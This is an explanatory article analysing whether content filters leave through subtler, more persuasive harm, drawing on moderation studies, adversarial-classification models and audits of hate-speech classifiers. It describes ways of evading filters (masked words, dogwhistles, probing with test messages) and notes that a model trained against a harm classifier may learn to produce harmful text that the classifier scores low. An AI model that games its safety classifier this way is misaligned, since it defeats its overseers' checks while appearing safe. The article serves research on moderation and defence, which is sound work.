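# Do output filters select for more polished and persuasive harmful content?

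## What does it mean to say that a filter selects for better-disguised harm?

An output filter scores how likely a text is to be harmful and blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. Email providers use such filters against spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). Social media companies use them against threats and hate speech, and AI companies use them on what their chatbots write. Every filter misses some harmful text, and a common worry is that the text it misses is subtler, better written and more persuasive than the text it catches, so that filtering leaves the public with a smaller but more dangerous set of harmful texts.

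A filter selects in the sense that a sieve does. It lets some things through and blocks others, so what passes differs from what went in. The worry that filters select for better-disguised harm goes well beyond that, and how far it is justified depends partly on how the filters work.

### How a filter decides

The core of a filter is a classifier, which developers build by fitting a statistical model to examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. OpenAI offers a typical classifier to software developers. For each text, it returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment or incitement to self-harm. The score expresses the model's confidence that the text belongs in the category, not how much damage the text would do. The developer using the classifier decides how to respond to a high score, and may hide the text, pass it to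 a human reviewer or act against the account.

A threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless text that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a harmful text that it lets through. The worry is about the false negatives, which are the surviving text. Raising the threshold lets through more harmless text and more harmful text, and lowering it blocks more of both.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a deliberately crude filter that removed comments based on ten words that strongly predicted toxicity. They ran it on an archive of 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of which human annotators had judged toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, of which 58% were toxic (its precision), but it caught only 33% of all the toxic comments (its recall). It therefore removed roughly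 24,000 harmless comments and left 67,000 toxic ones up. Because most comments are harmless, the filter still classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly, which is why Wei and colleagues think plain accuracy is a poor measure for regulators to ask for.

Commercial classifiers do much better than ten words, though their performance varies by type of content. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports scores that combine precision and recall over every possible threshold, where 1 is perfect. The classifier scores 0.95 for sexual content and only 0.64 for threatening harassment.

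Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved along this trade-off in January 2025, when it decided to allow more speech. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the amount of rule-breaking content that people saw stayed about the same in most areas. Violent and graphic content was an exception. Its prevalence rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to people sharing more of it and partly to its own effort to reduce mistakes, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. A better classifier can reduce the trade-off. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules behind one of its chatbot classifiers and retrained it. The new version diverted about 85% fewer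 biology requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic checked that it still generally flagged harmful ones.

Filters act at different points. An email filter checks messages before they reach the inbox. On Facebook, a classifier scores comments as people post them, and the platform hides those above one threshold and deletes those above a higher one, warning their authors. A chatbot developer can filter the user's request, the model's response, or both. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) compared these three options and found that filtering only the response gave users the most useful answers, while filtering both exposed them to fewer harmful ones.

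### Polish, disguise and persuasiveness

A lottery scam full of spelling mistakes has neither polish nor disguise. Correcting the spelling and smoothing the tone gives it polish, meaning fluency, correct grammar and a professional manner. But it still promises a fortune in return for bank details, so a classifier that responds to such promises may score it as high as before.

Now suppose the same thief sends two lines about an overdue invoice, like those accounts departments get every day. Such a message is disguised, meaning its wording hides a harmful purpose from a classifier. The same two lines would be honest if a real supplier sent them, so their surface features (words, spelling and style) reveal little about the sender's intent.

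Harmful content can be disguised without being polished. Masking a swear word with asterisks may get an insult past a classifier, but it doesn't make the insult more elegant, and any human reader will still understand it.

Persuasiveness is the measured effect of a text on what readers believe or do, so establishing it requires observing how readers respond, not just inspecting the text. The invoice note looks more dangerous than the lottery scam, and perhaps it is, but it might also go unread among real invoices.

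### What a filter changes

Some of the change in surviving text is sorting, a change in the average that comes only from which texts the filter blocks. Sorting doesn't require anyone to react to the filter. The commenters in the archive that Wei and colleagues used could not respond to a filter that researchers applied afterwards. The toxic comments that survived it still differ from toxic comments in general, because the filter removed the ones it could detect with its ten words.

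Authors may also react to a filter by changing their text because earlier versions were blocked, which is rewriting, or by giving up or posting something less harmful, which is deterrence. A Twitter trial that used a warning instead of a block produced both. In *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021), a classifier scored replies as users posted them, and users in the treatment group saw a prompt to reconsider when the score passed a threshold. They sent 69% of these replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. The researchers then labelled 100 of the revised replies. In 37%, the author had made the reply milder, which counts as deterrence. In 18%, the author had only masked a swear word, which is the kind of rewriting that people worry about. Another 23% showed no real change, and 3% had become more offensive. The trial cannot show what the users who sent their replies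 unchanged would have done if they had been blocked.

A machine can also do the rewriting. In one setup that *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* tested, the system rewords a flagged chatbot response until it passes the filter, instead of blocking it. The rewrites replaced the language that had triggered the filter with more general wording. In the configuration the researchers selected, users saw the same number of harmful responses as under plain blocking, so rewording a response to pass a filter does not necessarily get harmful content past it.

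Displacement means that authors or audiences move to places where the filter does not apply. *Detecting Harmful Content on Online Platforms* (Arora, Nakov and colleagues, 2021) leaves sites such as Parler and Gab out of its survey of platform rules because people commonly use them in place of Twitter to avoid its moderation.

These processes are hard to tell apart from the outside. If a filter discourages careless scammers but not careful ones, the average surviving scam becomes more carefully made, even though no scammer has improved.

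Training is a special case in which the author is an AI model that is being adjusted. A developer can use a classifier to score the model's outputs for harm, then change the model so that low-scoring outputs become more likely. The model may then produce less harmful text, or it may produce harmful text in words that the classifier scores low. The developer cannot tell which has happened by looking only at the scores.

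### Three claims in one worry

The *disguise claim* is that harmful text that gets past the filter is better disguised, on average, than the harmful text people would have posted without the filter. The *persuasion claim* is that this text is more persuasive, on average, than what people would have posted. The *harm claim* is that the filter increases total harm.

The claim that a filter selects for better-disguised harm is nearly true by definition. When a filter removes the harmful texts that score above a threshold, the remaining ones must have a lower average score, and disguise is whatever in a harmful text's wording keeps its score low. Audits find the expected pattern. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service, found that the service missed about one in nine harmful English test cases, and missed subtle cases more often than overt ones. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann,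 Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services and found that all of them let through too much implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without slurs.

This is only nearly true, because harmful text also survives for reasons unrelated to its wording. Facebook (2019) lists several, including slow review and mistakes about content that its systems or users had already reported. In the gambling cases of *SITO*, the service's risk score separated harmful from harmless texts perfectly, but the action it recommended still missed 14.4% of the harmful ones because of how the service turned scores into decisions. A low score also doesn't show that anyone was trying to disguise harm. The cases that the service missed most often included rumours and love bombing (showering someone with affection to gain a hold over them), both of which existed long before classifiers.

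No such argument supports the persuasion claim, which holds only if the features that lower a text's score in practice also make it work better on readers, or tend to accompany features that do. This is plausible for the invoice note. But a hint so veiled that its audience misses it works less well, and its author has put in extra effort or given up clarity or effect to get it past the filter. The harm claim requires further evidence, because a filter can make the average remaining text more harmful while greatly reducing the total harm. Supporting that claim means counting the texts that never appeared as well as those that moved elsewhere.

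### What would count as evidence

Whether a filter selects for better-disguised harm depends on how the harmful content compares with what people would have written without the filter. If the scam emails in today's inboxes are smoother than those of ten years ago, that proves little about filters, because spelling checkers and AI writing tools might have smoothed them anyway.

Platforms seldom switch a filter off to measure its effect, because other users would bear the consequences. The Twitter trial came close with its warning prompt, which it withheld from a random half of 219,052 users. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used 412 million Facebook comments and a substitute for random assignment. It compared comments that scored just below the deletion threshold with those just above it. The two groups are much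 alike, but Facebook is far more likely to delete the higher-scoring comments, so any jump in commenters' later behaviour at the threshold is the effect of deletion. Among first-time offenders, deletion reduced the number of further comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week by about 0.12 per person. This effect was large, since people just below the threshold averaged 0.23, and it lasted for the four weeks that the study covered.

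Both studies have a serious weakness here, because their measures can't distinguish an author who has stopped breaking the rules from one who has learned to word things more carefully. Katsaros and colleagues report that users in the treatment group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, but "offensive" means a high score from the same classifier that triggered the prompt. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues count only comments that Facebook went on to hide or delete. The Twitter team partly addressed the problem by showing 1,113 of the edited replies to human annotators. The annotators judged 34% of them not toxic, so people still found most of the edited replies toxic.

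This is why a sample of the text that passed is needed, and why someone other than the filter has to judge it. Statistics about removals cannot replace this sample. The share of removed hate speech that Facebook's systems found before any user reported it rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Facebook (2021) itself points out that this number does not show what the company is missing. The precision of about 91% on Facebook in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) does not show this either, because it measures only whether removals were correct.

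Facebook instead uses prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. It estimates this by sampling from what people saw, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. But if one surviving post in a thousand breaks the rules, reviewers must read a great many posts to find a few violations. Wei and colleagues show that grouping comments by classifier score and sampling within each group can save up to half the labour without biasing the estimate, because humans still make the final judgement.

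Pinterest has run a daily version for over a year, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). The enforcement classifiers' scores influence only which posts enter the sample, and statistical weights correct for that influence. A separate language model labels the posts, and people check a random portion of its labels. A post that the enforcement classifiers rate as safe can therefore still be sampled and counted as a violation. The language model may miss the same disguised violations as the classifiers, so the measurement depends heavily on the human checks.

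Even a perfect sample of this kind would not settle the persuasion claim, because a view is counted whether the reader ignored the text or sent money. Testing the claim requires showing readers both surviving and blocked texts and comparing what they then believe or do.

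## When does a filter make the text that gets through more harmful?

A filter can raise the average harm of the messages that get through while lowering their total harm. An invented example shows how this can happen and what it would take for the total to rise as well.

### A worked example

Suppose people send 1,000 harmful messages, each to a different reader. Of these, 900 are crude and sway 1 reader in 100, meaning they change what that reader believes or does. The other 100 are disguised and sway 3 in 100. Without a filter, the crude messages sway 9 people and the disguised ones 3, for a total of 12, or 1.2% of readers.

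If a filter then blocks 90% of the crude messages and 30% of the disguised ones, 160 messages get through. The 90 crude messages sway 0.9 people on average, and the 70 disguised ones sway 2.1, for a total of 3. The average per message rises from 1.2% to about 1.9%, because disguised messages now make up 44% of what readers see instead of 10%, but the total number of people swayed falls by 75%.

This is purely a sorting effect, since no author has changed a word. But a researcher who compared only the messages people received before and after the filter was added would find them over 50% more effective on average, and might well conclude that the filter had backfired.

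The average rises only because disguised messages sway more readers than undisguised ones in this example. If they swayed only 1 reader in 200, perhaps because many people missed their meaning, the same filter would lower the average from 0.95% to 0.78%.

Rewriting can cancel the filter's benefit. Suppose people disguise some of the 810 blocked crude messages and send them again. Each disguised message has a 70% chance of passing and then a 3% chance of swaying its reader, so 100 of them sway 2.1 people on average. The filter had cut the number of people swayed from 12 to 3. The total returns to 12 once people resend about 429 of the 810 messages in disguise, slightly more than half.

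| | Messages that pass | People swayed | Average per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Filter, nobody rewrites | 160 | 3 | 1.9% |
| Filter, 429 blocked messages return disguised | 460 | 12 | 2.6% |
| Filter, all 810 return disguised | 727 | 20 | 2.8% |

The figure of 429 is sensitive to its assumptions. If authors keep trying until a version passes, which is easy for anyone who can sample repeatedly from an AI model, 300 rewritten messages are enough. But if the rewritten messages sway fewer than about 1.6 readers in 100, the total stays below 12 even if all 810 are resubmitted once. So the harm claim depends on how many blocked authors rewrite and how persuasive their new text is.

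### How far sorting can move the average

The sorting part of the example applies to any filter. Filtering changes average persuasiveness by the covariance between a text's persuasiveness and its chance of passing, divided by the share of all texts that pass. The covariance is positive when more persuasive texts tend to pass more often. In the example, the covariance is 0.00108, and dividing it by 0.16 gives 0.675 percentage points, the rise from 1.2% to 1.875%.

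To see how large the effect might be with a continuous score, let S be a text's surface score (the classifier's harm score based on surface features) and P its persuasiveness, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Suppose that S and P follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation r, and that a text passes when S is below a threshold t.

In the econometrics textbook chapter *Limited Dependent Variables*, Greene (2010) calls this situation incidental truncation, where a cut-off on one variable shifts the average of another. Greene gives the example of an income survey that includes only people with a net worth of at least $500,000. Wealthier people tend to have higher incomes, so the survey's average income would be misleadingly high even though nobody's income had changed.

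The formula takes two steps. A text with score S has an expected persuasiveness of rS, so the average P among surviving texts is r times their average S. The average of a standard normal variable below t is -φ(t)/Φ(t), where φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at t and Φ(t) is the share of texts that fall below t. Therefore:

mean P among survivors = -r·φ(t)/Φ(t)

For example, when r = -0.3 and t = 0, texts with lower scores tend to be somewhat more persuasive, and the filter blocks half of all harmful texts. The ratio φ(0)/Φ(0) is 0.399/0.5 = 0.798, so the average text that gets through is 0.3 × 0.798 ≈ 0.24 standard deviations more persuasive than the average harmful text before filtering. If r is +0.3 instead, the average falls by 0.24 standard deviations. If r is zero, the filter has no effect on average persuasiveness, however strict it is.

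A shift of 0.24 standard deviations is modest. About 60% of the texts that get through are more persuasive than the average before filtering, compared with 50% without the filter, and the variance shrinks by only 6%. With the same numbers, a filter that blocks half of all texts blocks only about 20% of the most persuasive 1%, though fewer of these get through than would without a filter.

Stricter filters shift the average further. At t = -1, only 16% of harmful texts pass, the same share as in the worked example, and the average rises by 0.46 standard deviations. At t = -2, it rises by 0.71, but only about 2% of harmful texts pass. Few email filters could be that strict, because they would also block a lot of honest mail. Fawcett points out in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that losing a legitimate message is usually far worse for a user than seeing spam, so designers have good reason to tolerate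 some missed spam.

Blocking a text removes its effect from the total, so sorting alone can increase the total only if some texts have negative effects. A text has a negative effect if it is so crude that it repels readers from the author's cause. With r = -0.3 and t = 0, the total rises if the average text's effect is less than 0.24 standard deviations above zero, which means that at least 40% of the texts are counterproductive. That is conceivable for political propaganda but hard to believe for phishing, where a clumsy message mostly just fails.

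### Why a constraint should not help an author

In most settings, a filter increases total harm only if someone rewrites the blocked text and the new text is more effective than the old. The main objection is that there is no obvious reason why the new text would be more effective.

If an author already writes the most effective text available, a filter cannot lead them to write a more effective one. The filter only removes options, so any text that passes was also available before. The author can do as well as before only if some permitted text is as effective as the best text overall. Otherwise, evading the filter means writing something less effective.

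That loss is part of the evasion cost, and *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) includes it in its model of spam. The model starts with the email that makes the best sales pitch for the spammer's product and assumes that every change makes it less effective. Removing the product's name would presumably weaken the pitch more than removing most other words. The programmer Paul Graham predicted for similar reasons that filters would weaken spam.

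Given this objection, it is odd that the people who wrote the 900 crude messages in the worked example hadn't already disguised them, since doing so would have tripled the messages' effect with or without a filter.

One answer is that disguising messages takes effort. Suppose an author will disguise 100 messages only if doing so sways more than d additional readers. Without a filter, 100 crude messages sway 1 reader and 100 disguised ones sway 3, so the author disguises them if d is below 2. With a filter, an author whose crude messages are blocked can give up and sway no one, or send disguised versions, which sway 2.1 readers per 100 because the filter still blocks 30% of them. The author therefore rewrites if d is below 2.1. Authors with d below 2 were already disguising their messages, so the filter prompts rewriting only among those with d between 2 and 2.1. More than half of the blocked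 messages would have to come from this narrow group to produce the 429 rewritten messages that bring the total back to 12.

The same calculation shows a gap in the objection. The argument limits what the author gains after subtracting effort, but readers are affected by the text however much work went into it. An author with d = 2.05 is worse off because of the filter but now sends messages that are three times as persuasive. The band widens as disguise becomes more reliable, and would stretch from 2 to 3 if disguised messages always passed. So a filter can push even a perfectly calculating author towards more harmful text, if the extra effort was just too much to be worthwhile before.

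### Authors who were not optimising

Many people who post abuse are venting and want to say something satisfying, whether or not it convinces anyone. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, a founding paper on classifiers that face an opponent, acknowledge that real adversaries will often act suboptimally and leave the problem to future work. Since a venting author's first draft was not the most persuasive text they could have written, the objection does not rule out a more persuasive second draft.

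A filter that flags a word doesn't make a more persuasive rewrite likely. In the Twitter trial by Katsaros and colleagues, users who revised a reply after a warning made it milder about twice as often as they just masked a swear word. The trial did not measure persuasion, so this evidence is indirect. Still, someone who wasn't trying to persuade anyone has little reason to start because a filter flagged a word.

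Another exception is an author who wants to persuade but has settled into a mediocre habit. People can miss better options for years until something forces them to look. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems studied a strike on the London Underground that forced many commuters to try new routes. Some changes in behaviour lasted, which implies that a significant fraction of commuters had not been taking their best route. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances more, so misleading information was part of the reason they had missed better routes, and the effort of searching was unlikely to be the only one.

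By analogy, a block might lead a scammer to try a quieter style of message, find that more people reply, and keep using it even if the filter is removed. This can happen only if the author was wrong about what works, like a commuter with a distorted map, and can tell that the new text works better. Commuters know how long a journey took and scammers can count replies, but someone posting propaganda in a comment section seldom learns whether it changed anyone's mind. Those who can count replies also had the most reason to experiment before the block.

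Another difference is that commuters who had found nothing better could return to their old route when the strike ended, whereas blocked authors can't return to their original text. The authors who end up with worse text therefore offset those who happen to find better text. The study supports the idea that some authors would improve, but it gives no reason to expect that blocked authors improve on average.

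Tools that rewrite text almost instantly seem to be the most serious exception, because they remove the effort that kept crude authors from polishing their text. Lowd and Meek consider the limiting case in which every text is equally good for the author, who then loses nothing by switching to one that passes the filter. But a tool removes only the effort of rewriting. The author still loses something if the permitted texts work less well on readers, for instance because a scam can no longer ask directly for bank details.

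The comparison also changes when tools for disguising messages are cheap. Suppose everyone in the worked example has a free tool that turns crude messages into disguised ones. Authors who care about their effect will use it whether or not there is a filter, so all 1,000 messages are disguised. They would sway 30 people without a filter, but the filter lets only 700 through, and those sway 21. That is far more than the original 12, but the increase comes from the tool, and the filter still reduces the total by 30%.

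The filter would raise the total, from 12 to 20, only if authors ignored the tool until a block prompted them to use it. This seems more plausible for casual posters than for scammers, who have money at stake and therefore good reason to use a free tool even without being blocked.

### How the formal models treat evasion

Computer scientists have modelled the contest between filters and authors since 2004. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of what is now called adversarial machine learning, traces the field's beginnings to work on spam by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek. According to the review, these papers showed that a few careful changes could get spam past simple filters without making it much harder to read.

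Dalvi and colleagues model a game between a classifier and an adversary who can change harmful messages but not harmless ones. Each change to a feature, such as adding a word, has a cost, and getting a message past the filter brings a fixed gain. The adversary looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that gets the message through, and makes them only if that total is less than the gain. According to the paper, a spammer won't change an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product.

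Dalvi and colleagues tested naive Bayes, a standard filter that scores a message by adding up a weight for each word, based on how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail. Their data came from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The adversary gained 20 points for each spam message that passed and lost 1 point for each word added. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 once the adversary could add words.

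The researchers then gave the filter a model of the spammer. For each innocent-looking message, the new filter calculates which spam messages an optimal spammer would have turned into it, and how likely those are. The number of missed spam messages fell back to 93, and the filter blocked no legitimate mail. Rewriting therefore need not give spammers a permanent advantage, though this result depends on generous assumptions. The spammer and the filter's designer each know exactly what the other stands to gain and lose. The spammer also knows every weight in the filter but assumes that it was not designed to counter evasion, while the designer assumes that the spammer plays optimally. When the two sides kept adapting in turn, they never reached a stable state. Words that the spammer borrowed from legitimate mail became suspicious, the spammer dropped them, and they came to look innocent again.

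A filter's effect depends heavily on what the adversary may change. In the version with added words, the surviving spam is the original sales pitch plus padding, so it is better disguised but no more persuasive. In another version, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, to keep the meaning, and each replacement again cost 1. The ordinary filter then missed 408 of the 481 spam messages instead of all of them, because the other 73 had no disguise that fooled it at a low enough cost. Biggio and Roli describe a similar constraint on malicious software, which must still work after its author alters it to avoid detection.

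Lowd and Meek drop the assumption that the author knows the filter. In their model, the author starts with one message that passes and one that doesn't, and learns the rest by sending test messages and seeing which get blocked. The author wants the passing message that differs least from the ideal sales pitch, with each kind of difference given its own weight. Lowd and Meek proved that for some common filters and ways of weighting the differences, an author can get close to that message with a manageable number of tests.

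They also tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, counting each word added or obscured as one change. When the search succeeded, the disguise it found needed at most 50% more changes than the smallest possible one, and more than half the time it was within 17%. With a large dictionary to draw on, the median disguise took 23 changes against a naive Bayes filter and 10 against a filter of another type. The second filter put heavy weight on more words, and an author who can add or remove heavily weighted words needs fewer changes. The number of changes needed therefore depends on how the filter is built as well as on the author.

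The searches needed a median of 9,000 to 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the word list, which is far more practical for a program than for a person. The model also assumes that the filter stays the same and answers every test, and Lowd and Meek ask whether what the tests reveal would still hold if the filter were retrained often.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a game in which the filter moves first. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier, and the other, Contestant, then decides whether to change the input before Jury classifies it. Contestant gets +1 for acceptance and -1 for rejection, so it will change a input that would be rejected into one that would be accepted only if making the change lowers its payoff by less than 2. Jury wants its classification of the changed input to match the correct label for the original. The paper's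 opening example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who find out can improve their child's chances by filling an attic with unread books.

In this model, honest people adapt too. A good student may buy books to be sure of a place, just as an honest sender may reword an email that a filter would otherwise block by mistake. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, only harmful messages change. Honest people's adaptation matters when judging a filter, because a threshold high enough to defeat spammers also burdens everyone else.

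Hardt and colleagues measure the cost of changing a spam message by the revenue the spammer loses. If g(x) is how useful message x is to the spammer once delivered, changing x into y costs g(x) - g(y), or nothing if y is at least as useful. (The paper prints g(y) - g(x), but describes it as a loss.) For example, a message that leads readers to a malicious website is worth much less without the link.

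When the effort needed to change an input has roughly this form, Jury has a simple, nearly optimal strategy. It should judge each input by what is hard to fake, and set the threshold strictly enough to allow for Contestant being willing to spend up to 2 units of effort. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assumed that removing web links, phone numbers or other contact details took a spammer ten times as much effort as increasing the number of words or capital letters. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little, and even when the assumed effort values were partly wrong. But the researchers chose those values themselves and call them rather arbitrary.

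For more complicated cost functions, Hardt and colleagues proved that in general no efficient method can come close to the best classifier against strategic authors, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows, under a similar assumption, that it is also intractable to find a classifier that is only locally optimal, meaning roughly that no small adjustment would improve it. Developers of real filters therefore have to rely on approximations and repeated updates, which leaves authors some room to adapt.

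### What the cost function assumes

In all these models, harmful text gets through if the easiest way to disguise it takes less effort than passing the filter is worth to the author. If it takes more, the author gives up or gets caught.

None of the models lets an author benefit from changing a text except by getting it past the filter. Dalvi and colleagues penalize every change, and so do Lowd and Meek. Hardt and colleagues allow a penalty of zero but no lower, so their model would leave out any improvement from a rewrite that happened to be more useful to the spammer. The models are good evidence for the disguise claim because they show in detail how filtering leads to better-disguised text. They cannot test the persuasion claim, because they assume that evasion never makes a text work better.

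The worked example assumed the opposite, that disguising a crude message triples its effect. In the models' terms, the evasion cost was negative. Suppose instead that a rewritten message sways at most 1 reader in 100, the same rate as the crude message it replaces. If all 810 blocked messages came back once in disguise, the total swayed would be at most 8.7 people, more than a quarter below the 12 swayed without a filter. If authors kept trying until every message passed, the total would be at most 12.

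## Do classifiers detect harmful intent or only harmful wording?

An author can get past a filter that responds to particular words by dropping those words and keeping the insult, but has to give up some of the meaning to get past one that responds to meaning. Tests since 2020 show that many classifiers in commercial use respond mainly to wording. Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, are better at recognising meaning, but some harmful intent leaves no trace in the text, so no classifier can detect it.

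### Why classifiers learn wording first

A classifier learns to rely on any feature that helps predict its training labels, and in early hate-speech datasets swearing predicted them well. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) reports that swear words appeared in about 70% of the hateful examples in one widely used collection of tweets and 74% of those in another. The researchers who built both collections started from lists of offensive terms. A classifier trained on such data can identify most of the hateful examples by spotting swear words, and it has few examples from which to learn anything subtler.

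Classifiers can also use the names of minority groups as a shortcut. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) mentions a dataset in which over 93% of references to Jewish people were toxic. A classifier trained on it may treat the word "Jewish" as evidence of hate. It would then tend to flag harmless remarks about Jewish people and miss insults that don't name them.

The labels can also be unreliable, because annotators often see a post without its context. ToxicBERT, an older classifier, flags a sentence in which someone threatens to kill a person for leaving the dishes again. The sentence is probably a joke between flatmates, but it may be a real threat if it comes from a violent partner, and it is a quotation if it appears in a court report. An annotator who sees only the sentence has to guess, and a classifier trained on that label learns to reproduce the guess.

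The distinction between intent and wording matters because platforms write intent into their rules. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru et al., 2025), a review in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, compares such rules with the research on detection. Instagram, for instance, may allow users to repeat hate speech to challenge it if they make that purpose clear. TikTok's definition of hate speech covers content that is intended to attack a protected group or actually does, so intent is sometimes sufficient but not always necessary.

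The review found that little of the research could support rules like Instagram's. Of 42 papers describing datasets of online abuse, 20 mentioned intent in connection with the labelling and 15 gave annotators any context, such as the surrounding conversation. Only three did both and also asked annotators to identify the target. Of 168 papers on detection methods, just 16 added information about the user to the text, and that was the most common addition. The review explains how classifiers came to depend on wording, but it can't show what newer language models do. It covers work up to early 2024, and the most capable model it tried was GPT-3.5, which was already old by then.

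### Tests that separate wording from meaning

Researchers usually test a classifier on examples held back from its training dataset. If swear words predict the labels throughout that dataset, a classifier that only spots swear words will do well on the test. Four projects between 2020 and 2023 exposed this problem by building examples in which the usual shortcuts, such as spotting swear words, fail.

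*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test cases, in which harmless sentences closely resemble hateful ones. For example, a sentence declaring love for immigrants differs by one word from a sentence declaring hatred of them. Perspective, a commercial classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, recognised every direct threat. But it also flagged as hateful 84% of the sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it, 72% of those with reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the targeted group use about themselves), and 96% of those that negated something hateful, such as a statement that no member of some group deserves to die.

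Ambiguity does not explain these errors, because the sentences contained enough information for people to judge them. The researchers kept only the cases where at least four out of five annotators agreed with the intended label, which were 99.4% of the cases they originally wrote.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended *HateCheck* to ten other languages. Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial services in 2024 and found that the services still tended to block reclaimed slurs and replies that challenge hate speech.

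*Latent Hatred* concerns the opposite error, missing hate that contains no obviously hateful words. ElSherief and colleagues collected 4.7 million tweets from the accounts of American hate groups and selected those on the groups' favourite themes. They then discarded tweets that an existing classifier rated as offensive or that contained words from lists of slurs and profanity. The remaining tweets had, in effect, passed a crude filter. People labelled about 19,000 of them and judged roughly a quarter to be implicitly hateful.

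Perspective caught 61% of the implicit hate in the researchers' test set, but half of the tweets it flagged were harmless. The researchers trained their own classifiers on their data, starting from BERT, an earlier and much smaller kind of language model. The best version caught 73%, and about two-thirds of the tweets it flagged were hateful. It missed only 5.5% of veiled threats but 36% of tweets in a category that included glorifying hate groups.

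The researchers examined 100 of this classifier's misses and found coded symbols in only 15. The others depended on things like irony, background knowledge or an implied link between two halves of a sentence. Adding coded terms to a banned-word list would therefore have fixed only a small part of the problem. Researchers later used the dataset to audit the chat filter of the video site Twitch, which did far worse on it than Perspective had.

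*ToxiGen* tested whether better training data would help. Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to generate 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. For each group, roughly half the statements were meant to be toxic and half harmless, so that the group's name would no longer predict the label. About 98% of the statements contained no slurs or swear words. The researchers then trained an existing classifier, HateBERT, on this data.

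After training on machine-written statements, HateBERT more often gave a toxic text a higher score than a harmless one, a test on which guessing would achieve 50%. On statements from *ToxiGen* that people had checked, its result rose from 57% to 96%. On three collections of hate speech written by people, it rose from 47–60% to 66–71%. Much of HateBERT's weakness therefore came from its original training data. But most of what it learned from machine-written statements did not carry over to human writing, so a high score on one dataset is weak evidence that a classifier recognises implicit hate in general.

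Commercial services still performed poorly on *ToxiGen* two years later. In Hartmann and colleagues' tests, Amazon's service missed 52% of the dataset's toxic statements, compared with 8% in a collection of mostly explicit comments. It wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless texts in each. The explicit comments were also longer, which gave the service more text to analyze, so implicitness may not explain the whole difference.

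Perspective missed 75% of the toxic *ToxiGen* statements in the same tests, yet it scored a toxic statement above a harmless one 83% of the time. Its scores therefore distinguished the two much better than its yes-or-no decisions did. At the threshold the researchers used, it wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless statements. A lower threshold would have caught more hate but also wrongly flagged more harmless statements, so some implicit hate gets past a filter because of its threshold.

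The fourth project studied dogwhistles, expressions that most people take literally but that carry a second, often hateful, meaning for a narrower audience. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, compiled a glossary of 340. They inserted dogwhistles, slurs and ordinary group names into the same hateful sentences and found that Perspective rated the versions with dogwhistles as less toxic. Surprisingly, the versions with slurs also scored lower on average than those with ordinary group names. The researchers suggest that Perspective may not have recognised some slurs as referring to groups. Replacing a group name with a dogwhistle or a slur thus tended to lower the score, although the rest of the sentence was still plainly hateful.

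Mendelsohn and colleagues also asked GPT-3 what the dogwhistles meant. It gave the hidden meaning in only 8.5% of its answers when the prompt offered no help, and in 54.3% when the prompt defined dogwhistles and hinted that the term had a secret meaning. The higher figure is a poor guide to moderation, where the model gets no hint about which ordinary-looking phrase has a hidden meaning.

Knowing a dogwhistle's hidden meaning isn't enough to detect harmful intent either, because many of these expressions are usually innocent. A filter that blocked every use would mostly silence people who didn't intend the hidden meaning. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) followed up with a larger dataset that separates coded uses of a term from ordinary ones, and *IYKYK* (2025) examined whether language models can decode the private language of extremist groups.

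### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

Those datasets made it possible to test a filter on a working platform. Twitch is a live-video site where viewers comment in a chat. Its AutoMod tool holds back messages that a classifier flags, and the person running the channel chooses how strict it is.

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod from December 2024 to January 2025. They used automated accounts to post over 107,000 comments from four existing datasets in channels they had created and only they could see, then recorded which comments appeared in the chat. AutoMod's filters for discrimination and slurs were normally at their strictest setting. It caught 22% of the hateful comments and blocked 16% of the harmless ones.

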